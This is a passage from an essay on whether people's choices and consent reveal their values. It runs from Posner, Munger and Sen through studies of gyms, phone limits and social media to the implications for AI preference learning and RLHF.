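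We can put her objection in terms of how often someone accepts good deals and bad ones. When a woman accepted 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad, her yes raised an observer's estimate that a deal was good from 50% to 80%. Suppose she also tends to defer to anyone who seems to be in charge, and accepts 90% of good deals and 80% of bad ones when her doctor or her boss makes the offer. Her yes now raises the estimate only from 50% to 53%, even though she understands the offer and nobody has threatened or lied to her.

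Posner (1986), in *The Ethical Significance of Free Choice*, replied that West had misunderstood his position. He held that governments should normally leave voluntary deals alone if they do not harm others, but this principle limits the state and does not imply that every such deal deserves moral approval. He also complained that she had taken her evidence about human motives from fiction instead of social science, and had misread the fiction.

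Posner then sorted West's cases. Some involve mental illness, fraud or coercion, which economists and courts already treat as defects in consent. One of her examples is a woman who buys a dozen tomatoes almost every day, eats them with five plates of spaghetti and makes herself vomit. Posner agreed that nobody should presume the woman's purchases serve her interests, but he warned against calling people incompetent because their choices are odd, and pointed to the Soviet Union's use of a broad definition of mental illness.

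Other cases involve risk. Posner describes a patient with agonising back pain who is considering an operation that might paralyse him. If he goes ahead knowing the odds, his choice may have been a good one even if the operation fails. Posner concludes that a risky choice should be judged before anyone knows how it turns out.

Posner's reply works well as a defence of limited government. A state that set aside every agreement made out of deference would have to examine people's motives each time they shopped. But West had also challenged the assumption that people consent in order to benefit, and Posner says less about that. He argues that economics studies what people do, not what goes on in their minds. If so, an economist cannot tell from a patient's signature whether she agreed to surgery because she weighed the risks or because she has never contradicted a doctor.

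West's evidence has its own limits, since a story can show that a motive is possible but not how common it is. In a footnote, Posner cites research finding that workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, which suggests that they do more than follow orders. This is good evidence about jobs in which people can compare wages, but weak evidence about consent given on the spot to a doctor or a police officer, when people seldom have anything to compare.

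Posner also considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband. She is free to go, he says, and if she stays it may be because her other options are even worse. He offers this as a reason for the government not to break up families to protect wives from themselves. As evidence, her staying shows how bad she thinks her other options are, but very little about whether the marriage is good for her.

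### The robber and the surgeon

A robber stops a man in the street and offers him a choice between his money and his life. The man hands over his wallet. He would rank the possible outcomes as follows:

keeping both > losing the money > losing his life

His choice reveals that he prefers the second outcome to the third. To show that he gained from meeting the robber, it would have to reveal that he prefers the second to the first, and he does not. The woman's outside option when she bought her car was easy to overlook because it was the position she had been in before the dealer made his offer, whereas the robber created the man's outside option.

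A 2025 post at Econlib makes the same point about a kidnapper who demands $100,000. If the victim pays, both sides benefit compared with the situation the kidnapper has created, but not compared with before the kidnapping. Liberty Matters considers someone who gives in to a demand for sex to avoid a beating. In the standard language of revealed preference, that person has acted voluntarily and is "better off". Liberty Matters concludes that "better off" here means only that the person chose to give in, and that giving in to a threat does nothing to make the outcome legitimate.

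Rothbard would agree that the robber's victim loses, since he separates voluntary exchange from exchange under threat of violence and says "there is no third way". But a person's alternatives can be terrible even when no one has threatened violence. David Hume compared two men who promise money to stay alive, one to a robber and the other, badly wounded, to a surgeon. Hume thought the wounded man was bound by his promise, though he didn't find the two cases very different.

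One difference is that the first man would have kept his money if the robber had never turned up, while the second would have died without the surgeon. So the wounded man gains from the meeting, even if the surgeon charges him everything he owns. An observer who hears only "I agree to pay" cannot tell these cases apart, because he also needs to know how each man came to be in danger.

Nozick held that when other people limit someone's options, her choice among what remains is still voluntary as long as they had a right to act as they did. A worker with one miserable job offer accepts it voluntarily if every employer who turned her down had a right to do so. This test distinguishes the robber from the surgeon, but it means that agreement cannot be the whole standard, because we have to settle who was entitled to do what before we can say which agreements count.

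### Munger's six conditions

The economist Michael Munger wanted a more demanding idea of voluntary exchange. He called it "euvoluntary", from a Greek prefix meaning good or true. As he sets it out in AIER's *What limits should be placed on the ability of individuals to enter into negotiable agreements?*, an exchange has to meet six conditions:

1. Each side owns what it offers.
2. Each side is able to transfer it, and they communicate their agreement to do so.
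3. Neither side regrets the exchange afterwards, in the sense that each receives at least as much value as it anticipated.
4. The exchange does not impose large or dangerous costs on third parties who have not consented.
5. Neither side forces the other to trade by a threat.
6. Neither side would suffer harm by failing to trade, as a starving person would.

The robber breaks the fifth condition, and the wounded man's bargain with the surgeon fails the sixth. Munger added the sixth to capture what troubles people about markets. He cites the political philosopher Michael Sandel, who argues that a peasant who sells a cornea to feed his starving family is "coerced, in effect, by the necessities of his situation".

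Munger (2011) argued that governments should leave euvoluntary exchanges alone, and should generally permit exchanges that are not euvoluntary too. If someone tries to help the peasant by posting soldiers to stop him from selling his cornea, Munger points out, the peasant will not be grateful, because his family is still starving and he now has no way to feed them. In a passage quoted by National Review, Munger says that the inequality an observer notices is real but existed before the exchange, and that a ban leaves the weaker party "marooned" with the alternative that made him desperate. Munger says the same of sweatshops, and cites research by the economist Ben Powell to argue that they have tended to lead people out of poverty.

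If the peasant's situation is as Munger describes it, this is a convincing reason not to stop the sale. The peasant's agreement shows only that he prefers selling his cornea to letting his family starve, and he may value his sight as much as anyone else does.

But a government can often limit the terms of a deal instead of banning it. Guzmán and Munger (2013), in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*, discuss an example from notes by John Locke. Pedro has a horse that he would part with for £40. Juan urgently needs one, would pay up to £70, and has no time to reach the market. At any price between £40 and £70, both men gain. Locke thought £40 was the only just price, because a higher one would exploit Juan's urgency. If a rule capped the price at £40, Juan would still get his horse and would save up to £30. Mutual gain therefore does not settle what the terms of a deal should be, and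 Guzmán and Munger themselves conclude that some exchanges between a single buyer and a single seller are unjust.

Price caps can deter sellers who are free to walk away. Munger tells of the *Richmond*, a whaling ship that ran onto rocks with a valuable cargo of oil. Other captains took the oil in what amounted to a negotiated deal, and the ship's owners later argued in court that the deal had been made under duress. Munger points out that if captains expect courts to cancel such deals, they may decide not to risk their ships near the rocks. In his account, the insurers solved this by having a commission guarantee a price in advance, when no captain knew whether he would be the rescuer or the rescued. An agreement made then is better evidence of acceptable terms than one made on the rocks, because nobody yet had a reason to favour either side.

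### Gain by definition

In another article for AIER, Munger writes that a truly voluntary exchange is certain to leave both sides better off. The certainty comes from the condition that rules out regret. A buyer agrees only if she anticipates more value than she gives up. The condition requires that she receive at least as much as she anticipated. Put together:

value received ≥ value anticipated > value given up

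The claim that euvoluntary exchanges benefit both sides is true by definition, because a purchase that left the buyer worse off would for that reason not count as euvoluntary. No purchase could therefore be a counterexample.

Nobody can apply the condition when the deal is made, because it depends on how the deal turns out. A woman's purchase of a car was euvoluntary if the car runs well for ten years but not if the gearbox fails in the fourth month, although she signed the same contract in the same state of mind. Two people who buy lottery tickets at the same counter have made different kinds of exchange if only one of them wins. Posner advises judging risky choices before the result is known. Judging them this way would mean treating both players alike, and it seems the better way to decide whether a choice was free.

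The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. A buyer who pays $6,000 for a car she expects to be worth $8,000 to her, and finds it is worth $7,000, is disappointed but still $1,000 ahead. And the condition leaves open who measures the value received. If the measure is her feelings, a buyer who never learns that someone wound back the odometer has no regrets and so counts as unharmed. If the measure is her values, somebody has to work out what she values, which agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

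Guzmán and Munger replaced the condition with a requirement that there be no fraud and no psychological compulsion such as addiction. An observer can at least look for these at the time of the deal. The claim that both sides gain can now be false, because an honest seller and a buyer under no compulsion can both be wrong about a gearbox, and one side may know much more than the other without having lied. This makes the claim worth making, but it also means Munger can no longer be certain of it.

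Some critics tell Munger that people are too irrational to know what is good for them. He responds with the biblical story of Esau, who comes in exhausted from the fields and sells his birthright to his brother Jacob for bread and stew. Munger thinks most observers would say Esau made a bad decision. He argues that Esau was still allowed to make it, because a free society has to act as if each person can judge her own welfare, whether or not that is true. This may well be the right way for a society to treat Esau, but it means no longer claiming that his agreement shows he gained.

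### Quitting alone and quitting together

What a person is left with after refusing an offer can depend on what everybody else has agreed to. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with more than a thousand American college students. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked what each would pay, or need to be paid, to have everyone at their university deactivate, themselves included. Because the researchers might act on the answers, students had a reason to answer truthfully.

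| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user needs to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount a user would pay for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Active users who would be better off if the platform did not exist | 64% | 48% |

The second row shows that the average user would pay for a month in which nobody had TikTok. An economist who saw only the first row would conclude that TikTok makes its users much better off, because each of them has agreed to use it and would want $59 to stop. The two answers are consistent, because a student who quits alone misses what her friends are talking about, whereas if they all quit, there is less to miss. Her use of TikTok shows that she prefers being on it to being the only one off it. But like the two people who could not choose between meeting at *a* and meeting at *b*, she cannot show by acting alone whether she would rather everyone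 used it or nobody did.

Rothbard counted only preferences that people had shown in action, and outside the experiment these students had no action that would show theirs. When researchers offered them one, many used it. Buchanan could accept the result more easily. On his approach, it suggests a deal that people might make if someone could organise it. Not everyone would accept that deal yet, because about a third of active TikTok users were better off with the platform and would have to be compensated.

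Students may be more exposed to this pressure than other people, and a month without TikTok is not the same as a world without it. Still, the switch from wanting $59 to offering $28 is too large to be explained by careless answers, and the only thing changed was what the other students do.

### Consent or pay

In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union a choice. They could let the company use their personal data to target advertising, or pay about €10 a month, and more on a phone, for a version without adverts. Many European news sites already made similar offers.

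Almost everyone consents to offers of this kind. In a complaint against Meta, the Austrian privacy group noyb quoted the head of a company that runs them as saying that 99.9% of visitors agree to tracking when the alternative is a €1.99 fee. It also cited surveys in which only 3 to 10% of people wanted companies to use their data for targeted advertising. If both figures are roughly right, consent is almost no evidence of who wants tracking. Suppose 10% of visitors want it. Even if every refusal came from the other 90%, more than 99.8% of that group still agreed. An observer who learns that someone consented should still put the chance that she wants tracking at about 10%, even before allowing for how the design of the buttons may have steered her.

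Her consent can still be good evidence about the deal she was offered. If she dislikes tracking but would pay at most €3 a month to avoid it, accepting it is better by her own standards than paying €10. Meta can truthfully say that she preferred the free version to the paid one, and noyb that she did not want tracking, because they are comparing her choice with different alternatives.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the offer. It found that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest online platforms, entitles users who refuse to let a platform combine their data to an equivalent service that uses less of it. Meta objected that the Commission was forcing it to change its business model and offer an inferior service.

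Nozick's test gives Meta's position some support. A company that builds a service is normally entitled to charge for it, and a user who declines to pay has lost nothing that was hers. But this assumes she has no prior right to keep her data to herself when she uses a dominant platform, and European law gives her that right. Meta does worse on the test that separated the surgeon from the robber, because in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, nearly half of Instagram's active users would have been better off if it had never existed.

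In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give EU users a new choice from January 2026. They could share all their data and see fully personalised adverts, or share less and see less personalised ones. A user who agrees to full tracking under that offer could have had the service free with less tracking, so her agreement is much better evidence that she does not mind being tracked than agreement given to avoid a monthly fee.

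## The view that choices must be corrected first

Suppose a Facebook user agrees to full tracking because she thinks it covers only her activity on Facebook, when it also covers her visits to other sites. Her agreement shows that she would accept the tracking she imagined. To learn whether she accepts the actual tracking, an observer has to ask whether she would have agreed if she had known what it covered.

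Many philosophers and economists think a choice is evidence of what someone values only once the observer has allowed for the chooser's ignorance, faulty reasoning and weak self-control. They still take a person's own ranking of her options as the guide to her values, but they don't expect her behaviour to show that ranking directly.

### What an informed person would want

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's "manifest" preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her "true" preferences. In a 1977 essay he defined true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The buyer who pays $6,000 for a car with a wound-back odometer has a manifest preference for that car, but her true preference is presumably to keep the money.

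The philosopher Peter Railton saw that what an informed person wants for herself may not suit someone who lacks her information. A buyer who knew every fault in every car on the lot would not want to pay a mechanic for an inspection, but the actual buyer may need one. So Railton (1986) asked what an informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

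A doctor can predict what the informed Lonnie would say because the answer depends on one fact, but it is much harder to predict what a fully informed person would say about whether to have children. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati have questioned whether anyone could take in what each possible life would be like and still be a good judge for the person they were before. The method is therefore most convincing when the correction is small.

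### The smoker who thinks smoking is harmless

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a person who values smoking because she falsely believes that it hardly affects her health. Without that belief, she would not smoke. He asks whether an AI should help her smoke, and leaves the question open.

His account of how values fit together suggests part of an answer. People value some things for their own sake and others for what they expect them to bring about or prevent. On his account, the value of an outcome to someone is its value for its own sake plus the difference she expects it to make to everything else she cares about. Suppose the smoker puts the pleasure of smoking at 5 and serious illness at −100, and thinks that smoking raises her chance of illness by one percentage point. Suppose the true increase is 20 points. (All these figures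 are invented.)

As she sees it: 5 − (1% × 100) = +4

As it is: 5 − (20% × 100) = −15

The correction turns a reason to smoke into a stronger reason not to, although the smoker enjoys smoking and dreads illness exactly as much as before. Her preference for smoking and her hypothetical preference against it come from these same two values, but only the hypothetical one fits the facts, so it is the better guide to what matters to her.

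It doesn't follow that an AI assistant may quietly leave cigarettes off her order. That would treat an estimate of her values as permission, as the dealer does when he delivers a car unasked. The assistant can tell her about the risk instead. If she then stops ordering cigarettes, she has confirmed the estimate. If she keeps ordering them, the assistant can't tell from her order whether she enjoys smoking more than it supposed or wants to stop but can't.

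### Keeping only the sound choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a method that does not rely on a perfectly informed self. They start from what a person chooses, or would choose, in many situations. They then separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of a situation that may affect her choice but that a planner choosing for her would ignore. The order of a list and the time at which she chooses are ancillary conditions. A car's colour is part of the option, because it is the same whether she or the planner chooses the car.

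For Bernheim and Rangel, a person "unambiguously" chooses one option over another if she never picks the second when the first is available. If she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, the method does not rank them. Before applying this test, an economist may delete choices that are a poor guide, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, a step they call pruning.

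Take a woman who eats at a canteen that serves soup and curry every day.

| Day | How she chose | What she chose |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ordered ahead in the morning | Curry |
| Tuesday | Decided at the counter | Curry |
| Wednesday | Decided at the counter, after a label wrongly listed nuts in the curry | Soup |

She is allergic to nuts. If an economist keeps all three choices, he cannot rank the two dishes, because she has picked each of them when she could have had the other. If he deletes Wednesday's choice, she unambiguously chooses curry over soup. To justify the deletion he has to know that the label was wrong, that she read it and that she has an allergy, and none of this appears in the canteen's sales records. (On Thoma's approach he could get the same result by describing Wednesday's options as soup and a curry with nuts.)

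Now suppose she had also taken the soup on Tuesday, when there was no misleading label. Deleting Wednesday's choice would still leave a conflict, since she ordered curry in advance but took soup at the counter. One economist may trust the advance order because the smell of the soup could not tempt her, while another may trust Tuesday's choice because people know what they feel like eating only when they are hungry. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same dispute about choices made before an experience and at the time of it, and write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". AI researchers have since proved a more general form of this limit. Bernheim and Rangel's approach would keep both choices and leave the dishes unranked.

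Usefully, the method can't produce a loop, unlike the purchases of an inconsistent shopper. Suppose it ranked curry above soup, soup above salad, and salad above curry. Then the woman would never pick soup when there was curry, salad when there was soup, or curry when there was salad. If the canteen offered all three, she could pick none of them. But she would pick something, so the loop is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel add that no method can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice that the economist has decided to keep.

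This approach may rank very few options. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if an economist kept every choice a person might make in any conceivable situation, he might find so many conflicts that her choices gave him almost no guidance. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which choices he deletes, and the canteen's false label is an unusually easy case for deletion.

### Gym members who overestimated themselves

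The false belief behind a choice can be about the chooser's own future behaviour. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied the attendance records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. They looked most closely at 866 people who had chosen a monthly contract and paid full or nearly full price themselves. Over their first six months, these members paid an average of about $75 a month and went 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. They could have paid $10 a visit with a ten-visit pass. For the same number of visits, 80% of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Those who joined early in the study lost an average of $614 over their whole membership, out of $1,423 spent.

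DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that gym members who pay $75 a month go about once a week, but an economist who saw only their contracts would conclude that they go at least twice. The economist would reason that nobody pays $75 a month, when a single visit costs $10, unless they plan to go at least seven or eight times.

DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people at a shopping mall in California. Those who used a gym predicted an average of 9.5 visits in the following month, while members of the three clubs averaged 4.17. At $10 each, 9.5 visits would cost $95, so a person who expected to go that often would be right to take the monthly contract. When the researchers asked people to imagine going five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass. The comparison between predicted and actual visits is rough because the survey and the club records covered different people, but the gap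 is more than five visits a month, so even a sizable error would leave the predictions too high.

Some members may have known that they would go rarely and still have wanted the contract, because they hoped that free visits would get them to exercise. That could explain the high price per visit, but not why monthly members waited an average of 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, though they accept that pressure from sales staff could account for most of what they found.

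If people choose these contracts out of overconfidence, the contracts are poor evidence of how much they want to exercise, and an economist has good reason to set them aside. But the economist then has to decide what to use instead. Correcting the smoker's belief about cigarettes showed what followed from her values without changing them. Correcting a new member's belief about her attendance shows that she should buy the pass, but it doesn't show how much exercise matters to her. She may value being fit and keep failing to act on it, or she may value it less than she thought when she joined, and four visits a month are consistent with both.

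### Limits on one's own phone

An economist can avoid some of this guesswork by letting people say which of their own choices they want to prevent. For an experiment in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly selected group could also set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. In most cases they could not override a limit on the spot, and any change took effect only the next day.

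Allcott and colleagues found that letting people set limits on their own phone use reduced their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid the participants to set limits, but 78% set limits tight enough to constrain them and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. That is a small sum, but people who never used their phones more than they wanted to would have no reason to give up any money for a tool that only restricts their use.

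Unlike the people in the gym survey, these participants predicted their own behavior fairly accurately. The control group underestimated its future use by about six minutes a day, or 4%. Better information would therefore have changed little for most of them, because they already knew roughly how long they would spend on Instagram and wanted to spend less.

Allcott and colleagues use a model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on these apps. The figure is higher than 16% because the model includes habit, meaning that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. They urge caution about their results because they recruited volunteers through adverts on Facebook and Instagram at the start of the pandemic. They also used surveys to guide participants through setting limits to match their ideal screen time, which probably made the limits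 more effective.

The estimate also depends on a judgement about which choices count. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more today than one would have chosen in advance, so when a person's plan and her behaviour conflict, the plan is right by definition. Bernheim and Rangel's method would treat the conflict as a tie, as it does when someone orders curry in the morning but takes soup at the counter.

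The experiment gives some reason to trust the plan over the choice made in the moment. Participants lived under their limits for weeks, and most did not loosen them, though they could have done so any evening for the following day. But because of that delay, they always decided in advance, and wanting ten more minutes in the moment could not change that day's limit. While the limits were in force, participants also reported that they lost less sleep to their phones, used them less mindlessly, and had screen time closer to their ideal. These reports are better evidence, because participants could have said the opposite if the limits had merely stopped them from enjoying themselves.

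### Reflecting before choosing

People can also choose before they have worked out what they want. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they think they can only split it or fight over it. When they stop to think, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they wanted.

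London and Mohseni call this value refinement. A person takes an option that she has been treating as one thing, divides it into different versions and works out how much she values each. They prove that if she does this to her best current option before she chooses, she should expect to end up strictly better off, provided that four conditions hold:

1. Her current valuation of the option equals the average of what she expects to think of it after reflection.
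2. She thinks it possible that the versions differ in value.
3. She can choose which version she gets.
4. Reflection costs her nothing.

For example, suppose a woman's best option for a holiday is a week in Italy, which she rates at 10. She has not thought about whether to stay in a city or by the sea, and if she books without thinking she is equally likely to end up with either. She believes there is a 50% chance that reflection would show her to be indifferent, with both at 10, and a 50% chance that it would show one to be worth 14 to her and the other 6. Without reflection the holiday is worth 10 on average. With it, she can take the 14 if there is one:

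(50% × 10) + (50% × 14) = 12

The general proof works the same way. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, whatever the weights, and is above that average whenever the numbers differ.

If she would lose more by spending an evening reflecting than the 2 points she expects to gain from it, she should book the holiday without doing so. London and Mohseni also prove a version of the theorem that accounts for the burden of reflection. If each further round is equally burdensome and brings less benefit than the last, a person should continue for as long as the next round's benefit outweighs its burden. A choice made without much reflection can therefore be rational, and an observer may be wrong to dismiss it as careless.

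The theorem gives no reason to think that choices made before reflection are usually mistaken. By the first condition, the woman doesn't expect reflection to make Italy look better or worse on average. If she compared Italy with Spain, her booking is good evidence that she prefers Italy. But it is no evidence that she prefers the sea to the city, even if she ended up in a beach hotel. A travel company that recorded a taste for beaches would be inferring a preference between options she had never distinguished. A system that learns a reward function from her bookings could make the same mistake.

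London and Mohseni measure the gain by the person's values after reflection, so they assume those values should count for more than her earlier ones. This is easy to accept in their model, because reflection only makes her existing commitments more precise. They exclude experiences that transform what a person wants, such as raising a child, which changed what Holt wanted.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked people to reflect before a machine learned from their judgments. In the larger of their two studies, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples in orchards with different owners and explained whether the worker was behaving respectfully. A language model then guessed which features of the scene each person was relying on, suggested others they might have overlooked, and asked them to respond. In the smaller study,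 nine people went through a similar process with dilemmas about self-driving cars. Across both studies, a model given the whole dialogue predicted people's judgments 9 to 12% more accurately than one built without the reflective step.

But participants talked with the system first and then made the judgments that the model had to predict. If the system suggested that respect might depend on who owns an orchard, and a participant found this plausible, the suggestion could have changed her later judgments and made them easier to predict. The dialogue may have uncovered a standard she already had or given her a new one.

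### The chooser inside

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a similar doubt about correcting choices at all. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argued that behavioural economists tend to picture a person as a perfectly rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell. On this picture, an economist who removes the errors caused by the shell will recover what the inner chooser wanted. Infante and his co-authors saw no psychological evidence that such a chooser exists.

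They illustrated this with a cafeteria customer who, much like Sugden's man with the salad and the burger, has no false beliefs about either lunch. They imagined a "SuperReasoner" with the customer's feelings and unlimited knowledge, attention and self-control, and asked why the SuperReasoner should choose the same food wherever it was placed. If salad simply looks more appealing to the customer when he sees it first, he has made no mistake that better reasoning could correct. Removing every error would then leave his choices as inconsistent as before, which is why Sugden prefers to judge markets by the opportunities they give people.

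This is a serious problem for Harsanyi's definition, which assumes that each person has a set of true preferences that correction would reveal. It is less of a problem for Bernheim, whose main reply is that his method does not need an inner chooser. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, he had already described it as a way to respect choices directly, without assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. If the man's choice of lunch depends on the layout of the cafeteria, the method leaves salad and burger unranked and does not need an ideal self to rank them.

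But Bernheim still has to explain why an economist may delete some choices. If he can't appeal to what the person truly wanted, it is unclear why choosing soup on Wednesday was a mistake. In later work, including *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), he answers that a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options and would choose differently when she understood them. The woman misread what was in the curry on Wednesday and understood it on Monday, so the economist can delete Wednesday's choice and keep Monday's. He is comparing two choices made by the same actual person, which he can do even if she has no complete ranking of lunches in her head.

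This seems a good answer to the objection, but it does not fully support the claim that corrected choices show what people value. Bernheim and Rangel write that choices arguably deserve respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". If so, an economist who has pruned a person's choices knows which of them to respect, but he learns about her values only if he also assumes that her well-informed choices reflect them. That assumption is reasonable in the curry example but doubtful for the SuperReasoner, whose well-informed choices change with the layout of the room.

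### Who labels the errors

Whoever decides which choices were errors can let her own values influence the judgment. A personal trainer looking at the gym records might dismiss the evenings members spent on the sofa as errors and conclude that people care deeply about fitness. An economist who dislikes exercise might instead dismiss their decision to sign up, and conclude that they care very little. Both could say they were correcting for weak self-control.

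Economists have less room to impose their own values when they correct an error of fact. The canteen's label was wrong whether or not the person checking it likes curry, and the woman herself would agree once somebody showed her the recipe. The same is true of the smoker's mistake about her health. Bernheim's standard fits these cases well, since both people misunderstood what they were choosing. It does not obviously cover a man who knows exactly what he will lose by spending another hour on Instagram and does it anyway. An economist who adopts the standard to avoid imposing her own values therefore gives up much of the correction for weak self-control that this view was meant to provide.

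Letting people label their own errors partly solves this problem. In the phone experiment, participants set their own limits, and 22% of those who could set them either chose limits that did not constrain them or did not keep the limits they set. Some of these people may have been fooling themselves about how much they scroll, but others were presumably content with it. An assistant that imposed the average participant's limits on everyone would be correcting a mistake that the contented people had not made.

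## The view that values are not preferences

A woman promises to sell her car to a neighbour for $2,000. A stranger then offers her $3,000, but she still sells it to the neighbour. She knew about both offers and had time to think, so an economist would find no mistake in her choice. But he would be wrong to conclude that she would rather have $2,000 than $3,000, or that she is better off with the smaller sum.

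Some philosophers and economists think cases like this show that even a fully corrected choice can fail to show what a person values. In their view, the woman's values include promises, principles and ideals, which lead her to rank her options as she does but do not appear in the ranking.

### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished two reasons she might have for taking the lower price. She may like her neighbour and enjoy seeing him drive off in the car. Sen called this sympathy, and it could leave her better off despite the lost $1,000. Or she may not care about him and sell only because she gave her word, expecting to be worse off. Sen called this commitment. *Don't Explain* quotes his description of it as "counter-preferential choice".

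Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first boy says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got it. The second boy would be right if the first had wanted him to enjoy the large apple. But the first boy's anger suggests that he would have taken the small one only because he thought he should.

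A similar test works for the car. The neighbour might change his mind and release the woman from her promise. She would be disappointed if she was acting from sympathy, but if she was acting from commitment she would be relieved and ring the stranger. The record of a sale to the neighbour would be the same with either motive. An AI assistant that learned from that record that she likes giving neighbours a discount would offer one to the next neighbour, even though she has promised that neighbour nothing.

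Economists can add sympathy to a person's ranking by counting other people's welfare among the things she wants. They can also add the promise, by saying that she prefers $2,000 with her word kept to $3,000 with her word broken. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates preferences about one's own welfare from preferences "all things considered", which include moral and social concerns. The woman chose against her own interests but did what she preferred in the second sense, so calling her choice "counter-preferential" overstates the point.

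Once her ranking includes her promises, though, an economist can no longer use it to tell what is good for her. Sen complained that economists expect one ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

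Sen wanted to replace the single ranking with several, plus a ranking of those rankings, which he called a metaranking. The woman might have one ranking by her own welfare and another by what she owes people, and think it better to act on the second. This describes her well, but an observer now has to find out about two rankings and a metaranking, and he can learn little about any of them from her sale of one car.

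### Values with no common scale

Sometimes a person has no ranking for her choice to reveal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who has to choose between two countries. If she stays in her own, she keeps her political freedom but runs a severe risk of poverty. If she moves, she will be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, without thinking they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap.

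Philosophers often distinguish a gap from indifference by improving one option slightly. If the woman were indifferent, an extra $100 for moving would settle the matter. If she has a gap, she will be as torn as before. No reward function can represent this, because it has to give each option a number. Giving one option the higher number would mean that she prefers it, which she denies. Giving them the same number has a consequence that she also denies:

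moving + $100 > moving = staying, so moving + $100 > staying

She still has to live somewhere. If she moves, an observer may conclude that she ranks security above freedom, and a system that learned this from her choice might later recommend that she support a politician who promises the same exchange. Bernheim and Rangel's method would leave the two countries unranked if she were seen choosing each at different times. But few people emigrate often enough to make conflicting choices, so an economist who sees only one choice will have no evidence against that ranking.

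Some philosophers think that gaps are irrational because other people could exploit them. Suppose someone offers the woman $1,000 towards the costs of moving. She does not rank moving with the money above staying, so she might decline. If someone then offers her the move without the money, she might accept, because she does not rank staying above that either. She would then have moved without the $1,000 she could have had.

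Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, using an argument from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that the person can avoid the loss by never accepting an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. This works, but it makes her choices harder to interpret. She refuses the second offer because she has already turned down a better version of it, but an observer who missed the first offer would think she preferred to stay.

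It is hard to say how common gaps are. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that incomplete preferences exist. But carelessness, among other things, can also make choices inconsistent, so the figure does not show that half of the participants had gaps. People often trade one value against another in everyday decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can be good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, when people are willing to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort.

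### Four assumptions about AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use gaps between people's choices and their values as part of a wider case against what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI. They reject four assumptions they find in much of the research.

| Assumption | Their main reasons for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| People act roughly as if they were maximising a number that represents their preferences | People have limited time and attention, they do not rank every pair of options, and a ranking omits their reasons |
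| A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design or analyse AI systems by that standard | Rational agents can have gaps, exact maximising is often too hard to compute, and the theory does not tell anyone which preferences are worth having |
| A system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences | Her preferences change over time, vary with context and depend on other people |
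| A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Preferences are hard to compare across people, majorities can overlook harm to minorities, and such a system would concentrate power |

The point about reasons matters most when a system has to predict what someone would want in a new situation. Two people may both prefer the same film, one because it is funny and the other because it is beautiful. They have the same preference, but they should get different recommendations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first judges the options by each value separately, such as humour and beauty. She then weighs these judgments against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, before she finally acts.

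Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe RLHF. An annotator who marks one answer as more helpful than another is usually judging how well each answer meets a standard, not reporting which one she would like to receive. They illustrate the difference with a survey that asks people whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Their answers may be a good guide to what they would enjoy, but not to whether they think a developer should offer such a model, all things considered.

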